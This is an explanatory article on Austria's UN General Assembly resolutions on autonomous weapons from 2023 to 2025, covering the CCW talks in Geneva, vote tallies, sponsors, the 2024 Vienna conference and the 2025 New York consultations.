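# Austria and the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

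## What is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and why did Austria look beyond it?

Since 2023 Austria has led a series of UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons systems, which select targets and apply force to them without further human action once a person has activated them. Until then diplomats had discussed the subject mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a proposal. In the General Assembly, every UN member has a vote and decisions are made by majority. Austria wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its resolutions of 2023 to 2025 brought more states into the discussion but did not move negotiations out of the CCW.

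### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Suppose an army launches a drone over a stretch of front, programmed to strike any tank its sensors recognise. The officer who launches it knows the area and the type of target, but nobody knows at launch which tank it will hit, and nobody approves the strike beforehand. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) cover this kind of use, in which a weapon engages specific targets "that the commander or operator did not know of" when they activated it. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person picks the target and fires.

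Austria defined the weapons in much this way in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words. Not all states agree. UN documents usually add the word "lethal", and Laura Bruun's review of the 2021 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, found that India, Israel and Russia insisted on it. Most delegations wanted to drop it. Austria's reason for leaving it out is that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, protects civilians from injury as well as death.

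In 2021 the chair of the Geneva talks, drawing on a French and German proposal, suggested that states prohibit fully autonomous systems and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that a legal distinction based on degree of autonomy would be workable. Chile thought the definition could wait until treaty negotiations began.

States also disagree about what the human has to do. In 2021 most wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel, the United States and others opposed the term, and the talks never settled whether the law calls for control, judgement or involvement. The choice of word could matter a good deal, because a commander might exercise judgement before launching the tank-hunting drone and then leave it alone for hours, which many people would hesitate to call control.

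### Two forums, two ways of deciding

The main text of the CCW is a framework that sets out how states join and how they can add rules, but it bans no weapon itself. The rules on weapons are in annexed protocols, each covering one kind. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol of 1995 is perhaps the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, since states agreed to it before any army had used the weapon.

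A state that joins the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) must accept at least two of its protocols but may decline the rest. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the convention, but only 99 to the protocol on explosive remnants of war.

A protocol on autonomous weapons would work the same way. Any party can propose one. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. An adopted protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only those that accept it. Russia or the United States could therefore let the conference adopt a protocol and then decline to join it.

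Adoption is the hard step because, by custom, any party can block a decision by formally objecting, although no article of the treaty contains this rule. The political scientist Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the custom to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The treaty requires states to adopt later protocols "in the same manner", which gives every party something close to a veto.

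The General Assembly has 193 members, 67 of which have not joined the CCW, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. These include Indonesia, Iran, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, where every member also has a seat, and then to the full Assembly, and a majority vote is enough to pass it. In 2022, the First Committee approved a draft on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons by 141 votes to 12, with 31 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament diplomacy. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of those twelve states could have blocked the text there.

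General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind any state, even one that voted in favour. However, the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, which then binds the states that join.

### Eight years of talks in Geneva

The CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began in 2014. At the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may attend. The group was given ten days of meetings in its first year, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill (United Nations, 2017). Its task was to explore options and recommend some of them. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

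The group agreed on little else. According to Bruun, it was divided from the start over whether existing law is clear enough or autonomous weapons need new rules. Early on, the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) described the law of war as "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons.

American diplomats also argued that autonomy could spare civilians, first in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) gave examples: munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. The most ambitious example was automating the identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy". In 2021 France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued that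 humanitarian law nowhere explicitly requires human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may improve compliance with it. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC answered that the law demands value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. The usual example is weighing likely civilian deaths against a military gain.

The American argument has some merit, since a munition that finds the right vehicle should do less harm than a barrage across the whole field. But the dispute is mostly about choosing lawful targets, which is different from hitting them accurately. The argument is also stronger against a total ban than against the rules the ICRC proposed in 2021, which would leave many systems legal.

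In 2021 the expert group met for 20 days, more than in any previous year, to prepare for the Sixth Review Conference. A draft of its report proposed a new group with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". On the last day, a small number of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove the draft's substance, according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

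The Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, ended without a negotiating mandate. The parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days in 2022. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct found little support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, which it said were all investing heavily in military AI. The Japan Times named Japan alongside the United States.

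Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, claimed that a majority of countries wanted a treaty. It named 40 states that had called for new law, at a time when the CCW had 125 parties, and said dozens more had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Support was broad, but it is harder to know how many of those states would have pushed for a treaty against opposition from the United States or Russia.

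Campaigners argued for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states had already done to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) recommended either an independent process like those or one with a mandate from the General Assembly.

### How the issue reached New York

Austria's first move in the General Assembly was a joint statement on behalf of 70 states, which Alexander Kmentt, then director for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation at the Austrian foreign ministry, read to the First Committee on 21 October 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) called it the largest cross-regional statement in UN discussions of the issue. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan signed, but Russia, China, India and Israel did not.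 Six signatories had not joined the CCW: the Bahamas, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Fiji, Kiribati, Namibia and San Marino.

Such a broad group could agree only on loose wording. The 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) asked for "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" by humans, combining all three rival terms. It called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without mentioning a treaty. But it did record growing agreement on the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others.

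Although the United States signed, it continued to support the expert group's work in Geneva. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and France all supported that work in their own speeches that month.

The demand became much more definite a year later, on 5 October 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Their text, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, is a version of the two-tier approach. They wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave control by machine-learning algorithms as an example. For other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force,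 along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. They called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, that December.

By August 2026 no negotiations had begun. The United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026) carried a renewed appeal from Guterres and Spoljaric on 25 August, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line. The appeal did not ask for a blanket ban, as PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted, and the two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons in battle. In the full text from the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric, the treaty's two most prominent advocates, still described the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November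 as "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations, even after three years of Assembly resolutions.

### What Austria wants

Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* counted Austria among the states calling for a total ban in 2021. In its 2024 submission, Austria proposed a narrower ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. It would regulate all others to keep "meaningful human control".

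The clause about attacks on people is the vaguest part. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people directly. Austria's wording could mean the same if every such attack violates dignity, or it could allow exceptions.

The submission is more concrete about human control. The user must understand how the weapon functions, assess the place where it will operate and, where necessary, limit the duration, the area, the number of engagements and the types of target. An officer using the tank-hunting drone would need to know how its sensors distinguish a tank from a tractor and whether farmers are still working nearby, and would set the length and range of the flight accordingly.

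Austria argues for acting quickly because the technology is advancing fast and could lead to an arms race, a lower threshold for war, and cheap weapons in the hands of armed groups. It called this a possible "Oppenheimer Moment" and backed the 2026 deadline. It also expects police forces and others to use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, so it wants the discussion to cover human rights law and international criminal law as well.

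In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) gave the Geneva talks' focus on humanitarian law as one reason for working in New York too. He was speaking in April 2026 to Asian and Pacific officials, many of whose governments have never joined the CCW. He argued that all countries will face the consequences of these weapons, and that the Assembly can "democratize" a discussion that some states cannot join and others cannot afford to attend. Through its resolutions, the Assembly also tells the expert group that the wider world expects results.

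Kmentt was one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Austria hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2014 and co-sponsored the 2016 General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations on the treaty. States adopted it in 2017 without any nuclear-armed state taking part. In April 2026 Kmentt, by then Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said he hoped that the expert group's draft would become the basis for negotiations on autonomous weapons and that the November conference would decide the way forward. He did not propose repeating the Assembly process used for the nuclear treaty.

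### The argument at home

Austria's parties agree that the government should work for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Parliament adopted an all-party motion urging this in April 2024. On 30 November 2026 the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house, unanimously backed a similar motion, as APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports. The later motion came from the governing coalition of the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS. It asks the foreign minister to keep pressing, above all at the UN, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over target selection and the use of force, for a legal framework covering all other autonomous weapons, and for a common EU position.

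The Greens wanted a national law as well, and their own motion called for Austria to ban fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and that select and attack human targets. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP replied that the coalition shared practically all the Greens' core demands but had misgivings about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens countered that Austria needs a ban at home to argue credibly for one abroad. He has a point, because the coalition's motion deals only with diplomacy and doesn't limit what the Austrian army may buy or use. Stögmüller added that, as far as he could tell, the resistance to a national law came from a single section of the defence ministry.

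## What did the General Assembly resolutions ask for, and who voted for them?

The General Assembly adopted Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with more than 150 votes in favour. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report on governments' views, in 2024 for two days of consultations in New York, and in 2025 for the CCW's parties to finish a text they were already working on, but it did not ask anyone to start negotiating a treaty.

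A UN resolution opens with a preamble that gives the background, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that contain the requests and decisions. Diplomats argue hard over the verbs. The Assembly can "note" a proposal without committing anyone to it, and it "calls upon" governments when it wants to urge them to do something. In these resolutions, it "decides" only matters concerning its own meetings and agenda.

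### 2023: a request for views

The UN General Assembly's resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. In the second, it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report to the next session. The third extended the request for views to the ICRC, international and regional organisations, campaigners, scientists and industry. The fourth put the subject on the next session's agenda.

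The agenda item was probably the most useful of these to Austria because it guaranteed a debate the following year. Both later resolutions renewed it.

Diplomats had prepared the text through consultations in Geneva and New York (Stop Killer Robots, 2023), and it appears to be a compromise. Austria prefers to leave out the word "lethal", but the title and the request for views both include it. The preamble also includes the American argument that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", a phrase the Assembly kept in all three resolutions. Computer Weekly quoted the British branch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which supports a treaty. The branch called the text a significant step but accepted that it did not call for negotiations.

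### The report of 2024

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88), the report that the Assembly had requested, in July 2024. It covers the views of 33 civil society organisations and 73 states, fewer than half the number of states that had voted to request it. The first 19 pages contain a summary and his conclusions, and the remaining 160 reproduce the replies.

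The summary covers definitions, challenges and possible benefits, the talks so far and the next steps. No government has to accept it as a statement of its own policy, because it is "without prejudice to their individual positions". This wording comes from the reprint in the *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations produced for a student simulation of the First Committee.

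In its 2024 resolution, the Assembly identified one "broadly shared view", that the world should address the problem "with utmost urgency", above all through the expert group. The states thus agreed that the work was urgent and largely agreed on where to do it, but they remained split on whether it should produce a treaty. Some wanted new binding rules, while others thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient. They also disagreed, as they had in Geneva, about how to define the weapons.

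The call for a treaty by 2026 is Guterres's own. He first made it in 2023 and repeated it in the report's conclusions, separately from the summary of states' replies. Readers can easily mistake his call for the states' position. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), for example, introduces the replies with his joint appeal with the ICRC president. The Assembly had asked states how to address the challenges, which can be done in many ways without a treaty. Austria backed the 2026 deadline, but states that wrote only of urgency did not.

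### 2024: two days in New York

Resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is the most substantial of the three, with twelve operative paragraphs. The Assembly welcomed the report and invited the CCW's parties to take it into account. It encouraged all states to join the CCW and to take part in the expert group, if only as observers. It also called on the group to fulfil its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025".

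The resolution's main decision was to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. These were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, and to observer states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society. Participants were to discuss the report, including proposals that the expert group had not examined in detail. This gave Austria a place to raise issues that the Geneva talks had largely left aside, such as human rights.

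To reassure the expert group in Geneva, the Assembly said the consultations were to proceed "in full complementarity with" the group and help it fulfil its mandate. It invited the group's chair to brief the participants, and the meeting was to follow a session of the group if possible. The text did not give the consultations power to negotiate or adopt anything.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described the result as a new forum under UN auspices. That description is generous, because the forum was a two-day meeting with no provision for a second, but the Assembly had never before arranged talks on the subject for its whole membership. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) also welcomed the talks, but complained that a few heavily militarised states had got the text narrowed.

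The preamble went further than the previous year's in two places. The Assembly added international criminal law, under which courts can try individuals for war crimes, to the law it listed as applying to autonomous weapons. It also noted Guterres's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Because the Assembly only noted these calls, a state could vote for the resolution while disagreeing with him.

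### 2025: back to Geneva

By autumn 2025 the expert group had a "rolling text", a draft set of rules that its Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. When Austria introduced that year's draft resolution in the First Committee, it said that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority, but the resolution called for much less.

Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the UN General Assembly encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges" but did not arrange any. In the second, it stressed the urgency of addressing the matter within the purposes of the CCW and of bringing more states into the convention. In the third, it called on the CCW's parties "to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations". In the fourth, it kept the matter on its agenda.

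The third paragraph is the closest the Assembly came to asking for a treaty in these years, but it still falls well short of doing so. The parties were to work towards completing the elements without a set date, whereas the 2024 resolution had named the end of 2025. Negotiations would follow at an unspecified time. An "instrument" also need not be binding. The expert group's mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so either a political declaration or a protocol could satisfy it.

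Supporters of a treaty could find some encouragement in the words "future negotiations", which had no equivalent in the operative paragraphs of 2023 or 2024. They also had reason to think the rolling text was worth finishing. But Stop Killer Robots (2025) was disappointed that the resolution did not launch negotiations.

The preamble also changed. In 2024 the Assembly had noted Guterres's calls to conclude negotiations urgently. The new resolution instead notes his calls to "commence" them and his remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". The draft of 14 October still listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, but the adopted resolution mentions only the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. Austria had wanted the discussion to cover criminal law, so this was a concession, although the omission doesn't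 change which law applies. The four operative paragraphs passed exactly as Austria and its partners had drafted them.

In October 2026, 163 states supported another text in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee a year earlier and one fewer than in 2023.

### The votes

The final column of the table is the number of the UN's 193 members left once the recorded votes and abstentions are subtracted.

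| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 78/241 (2023) | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| 79/62 (2024) | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 80/57 (2025) | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

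Much of the change in the full Assembly's yes votes, which rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024 and then fell slightly, comes from how many states voted. In 2023, 26 states cast no vote on 22 December, the Friday before Christmas. In 2024 only nine didn't vote, and the 166 yes votes were a record, as Human Rights Watch noted. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes that year's increase from 161 yes votes in the committee to 166 in the Assembly to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which all voted yes in the Assembly.

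The share of participating states that voted yes hardly changed, staying between 90 and 93 per cent in all six votes. It was lowest, by a small margin, in the 2024 vote that drew the record number of yes votes. In the committee, yes votes fell from 164 in 2023 to 156 in 2025, but eight more states were absent and the numbers voting against and abstaining were the same.

Some states also changed their positions from year to year, which the totals don't show. In the First Committee in 2023, Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against. China, Israel, Türkiye, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and the United States voted in favour. A year later only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, so India had stopped opposing the text outright and North Korea had moved from abstaining to opposing it. In 2025 the United States joined Russia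 in voting against. China was not among the 164 states that voted in favour in the Assembly that December.

The American switch probably matters more for the prospects of a treaty than any change in the vote totals. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution that set up a new meeting in New York. In 2025 it voted against one, even though that resolution set up nothing and directed its main request to the CCW, the forum the United States had always preferred. The phrase about future negotiations may have been part of the reason. But the change seems to have come more from American policy than from Austria's drafting, because the United States opposed other texts on military AI at the same time.

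The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two of these, which the First Committee approved on 6 November 2025, the same day as Austria's draft. One dealt with military AI in general and passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Both are separate from resolution 80/57, though news reports can make them hard to tell apart. The nuclear vote shows that dozens of governments will abstain on an AI resolution when it touches a sensitive part of their defence policy.

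### Russia's objection

Russia gave procedural reasons for its opposition in 2023. Its delegate told the First Committee that the draft "seeks to undermine what was created under" the CCW, according to the UN press release reprinted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The worry about a parallel process has some merit. If states can take the subject to the General Assembly whenever the CCW talks disappoint them, they have less reason to compromise in those talks, and the governments whose armies matter most may stop taking part in either forum.

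The charge is hard to sustain against the 2023 resolution, though. The Assembly praised the expert group's work as "ongoing and valuable" and named the group as the main channel for addressing the problem. The resolution added only a report and an agenda item. Russia had a better case against the 2024 text, which created a second forum for talks, though only for two days.

The 2025 vote is harder to explain in this way. According to a machine-made record from UN Transcripts, Russia's delegate reaffirmed its commitment to the CCW on 24 October, called for more states to join it and welcomed the expert group's "meaningful work". The resolution before the committee asked for much the same things, including wider membership of the CCW and completion of the group's text. Russia still voted against it, so its objection can't have been only about the forum. Russia had long argued in Geneva that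 existing law is enough, and a resolution that looks ahead to negotiations conflicts with that position wherever they take place.

In the 2023 debate, other governments discussed the weapons themselves. Egypt, which has not joined the CCW, told the committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

### Who put their names to the drafts

Sponsoring a resolution shows slightly stronger support than voting for it, because a sponsor backs the text before the vote. The list of sponsors changed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

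The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists 27 states, including Austria, as sponsors of the first draft. Ten were NATO members: Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, North Macedonia and Norway. The 2025 draft began with 21 sponsors, and the General Assembly's later record adds ten more, including Armenia, Colombia and the State of Palestine. Belgium was the only NATO member still sponsoring. Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala, Moldova, Tonga and Venezuela had joined since the first draft.

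The change in sponsors doesn't necessarily show weaker support for the resolution. The Netherlands was chairing the expert group and may have wanted to stay neutral, and a government can vote for a text without sponsoring it. But Austria's partners in 2025 included far fewer of the European states with close military ties to the United States. Several of the new sponsors have small armed forces and would give up little under a treaty. If the aim is eventually to bind the countries that build these weapons, the loss of Germany, Italy and Norway as sponsors is a bad sign.

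### What a yes vote means

Resolution 78/241 requested a report from the Secretary-General, 79/62 called for two days of consultations, and 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to work towards finishing their text. Voting for these resolutions does not oblige a government to join a treaty, or even to support one. The United States voted yes twice without accepting that a binding treaty was necessary.

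The votes show that very few governments will openly oppose discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. Only six voted against in the full Assembly, which is a small number for a text on weapons. The request for a recorded vote on Austria's draft in the First Committee is weak evidence of opposition, because such votes are common there. According to UN Press, the committee adopted only 14 of its 63 texts without one in 2025.

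The votes also show interest among states outside the CCW. The CCW includes 126 UN members, so at least 38 of the 164 states that voted yes in December 2025 did not belong to it.

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text is a better measure of how many states want negotiations than the Assembly vote. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on that basis. By September 2026 just over 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, by Automated Decision Research's count. That is less than half of the 164 that voted in favour in the Assembly, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the Geneva statement was an appeal to the CCW's parties and the Assembly vote was open to all UN members. Supporting the text as a basis for negotiations also does not commit a government to making the result binding.

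In the October 2026 committee vote in New York, 163 states supported the resolution. At the Review Conference in Geneva in November, however, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to an agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

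## What did the meetings in Vienna and New York achieve?

In April 2024, between its first and second General Assembly resolutions, Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. In May 2025, governments met in New York for two days of consultations that the General Assembly had arranged in resolution 79/62. Neither meeting had the power to adopt rules, but they spent more time than the Geneva talks had on human rights, policing and the spread of weapons to armed groups, and states outside the CCW could take part. Afterwards, more states said they were ready to negotiate, but there is little evidence that the meetings persuaded them.

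### From Costa Rica to Vienna

Five regional conferences preceded the meetings in Vienna and New York. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments, and more than 30 of them adopted a communiqué calling for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). Luxembourg held a conference that April. In September the Caribbean Community issued a declaration much like the Costa Rica communiqué, and in December the Philippines hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific. At a conference in Sierra Leone in April 2024, West African states called for "new legally binding rules".

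Austria's conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", followed on 29 and 30 April at the Hofburg palace. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists the programme. Foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg opened the conference, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gave the keynote speech. The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke on two high-level panels, as did Spoljaric of the ICRC and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. Four expert panels discussed the future of war, human control and legal accountability, human dignity, and how these weapons might change people's relationship with technology.

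Over fifty states then made statements, including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom. India and Israel are not on the list of speakers.

Observers disagreed about Austria's aim. Kmentt had said that Austria wanted a broader discussion than the expert group's mandate allows, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) reports that Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the centre, argued that the aim was to push states to break with the existing talks. If so, Austria didn't follow through, since its next two resolutions supported the Geneva group. It also let the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, speak at the Vienna conference. He hoped the exchanges would "energize our discussion" in Geneva, and reminded the audience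 that the important actors already took part there (in den Bosch, in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*).

### Where the states in Vienna differed

In *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, Klare (2024) found near-universal agreement that using autonomous weapons without persistent human control would be inconsistent with law and morality. Participants disagreed about how to respond. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the CCW "a dead end" and wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty. According to Klare, most of the states agreed with Aguirre, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to continue in the CCW.

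This division probably treats two questions as one, because a government can want a treaty and still want to negotiate it in Geneva. Türkiye preferred the CCW, but the Future of Life Institute counted it as a supporter of a treaty. Klare lists Germany among the states that agreed with Aguirre, yet a year later Germany joined a statement opposing any process outside the Geneva group.

### The chair's summary

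The conference ended with Kmentt reading out a chair's summary, which Austria issued as host to sum up the expert panels. The delegations did not negotiate its wording, so it was not binding, but Austria could use firmer language than 144 governments would have accepted in a joint text.

Austria reported a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, with a ban on weapons "that are ethically unacceptable" as well as on those that cannot be used in accordance with international law. The ethical clause went further than the joint statement of 2022, which based its proposed ban on humanitarian law alone. Under Austria's wording, states could ban a weapon on moral grounds even if an army could use it lawfully. Austria, the host, based its judgement of "convergence" on two days of speeches, and no delegation had voted on it.

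Austria wrote that human control "must prevail in the use of force". Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) quotes two further passages, in which Austria called the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue" and warned that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict.

The summary closed by affirming "our strong commitment to work with urgency" towards an international legal instrument. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) attributed these words to "the group", but at that point only Austria, not the whole conference, had made the commitment.

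Austria also called the present "our generation's 'Oppenheimer moment'", a phrase Schallenberg had used in his opening speech. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and argued for international control of nuclear energy after the United States had dropped two of them. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, explains the comparison in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). He argues that states can still make rules before the weapons spread, but that the chance is disappearing quickly. He concedes that such weapons or their forerunners already exist.

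The comparison works less well for enforcement, because an atomic bomb needs scarce material and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Bilgeri himself expects autonomous weapons to spread fast and well beyond a few powerful states. That strengthens the case for acting early but makes any ban harder to police.

### Who endorsed it

Austria timed the conference to feed into the report that the General Assembly had requested from Guterres. Governments were to send their views for it that May. Austria invited the states in Vienna to associate themselves with the summary's "key points", according to *Vienna Conference* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty. Austria then sent the summary to Guterres as a contribution separate from its national submission.

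Austria (2025) told the New York consultations that 40 states had associated themselves with the summary by May 2025, but did not name them. Roughly a hundred of the governments that went to Vienna had therefore not signed up a year later. Those that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, such as the United Kingdom and the United States, had an obvious reason to hold back. But many supporters of a treaty must have held back too, because in 2024 the Future of Life Institute counted 119 states in favour of negotiating one. Some may have seen no need to endorse another country's summary when they could send Guterres their own views.

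### Two days in New York

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) counted officials from 96 countries, well below the 144 in Vienna and the 166 that had voted to hold the meeting. The UN's disarmament office organised the consultations, and Adedeji Ebo, Nakamitsu's deputy, opened and closed them. In video messages, Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their call for a treaty by 2026.

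In den Bosch explained the expert group's draft to the newcomers, including the question of how much human involvement is enough. He asked whether an operator taking a weapon out of its box before use counts as human intervention. "Probably not", he said, but the group still had to decide what would count (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

Sessions followed on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, and then one on the regional and Vienna conferences. The meeting produced no negotiated text. UNODA's official page (2025) lists Ebo's closing remarks but no summary.

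### What New York added to the Geneva agenda

Human rights came up in every session, according to *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* (Acheson, 2025), written by a campaigner who favours a ban. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life. This matters because human rights law is much stricter about killing than the law of war. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier on sight, but a police officer may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A machine that fires at anyone matching a profile might therefore be lawful on some battlefields but never in policing.

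Several participants raised the use of autonomous weapons in policing and border control. Malawi warned that algorithms could become a "catalyst of wanton killing" driven by hatred of people's skin colour or gender. Amnesty International said that much of the underlying technology, such as remote facial recognition, is inaccurate and biased.

Austria asked the most useful question of the two days, which was what human rights problems would remain unsolved if the CCW agreed on an instrument that prohibited some autonomous weapons, regulated the rest and required states to review new ones. Police use is the obvious candidate, since the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict.

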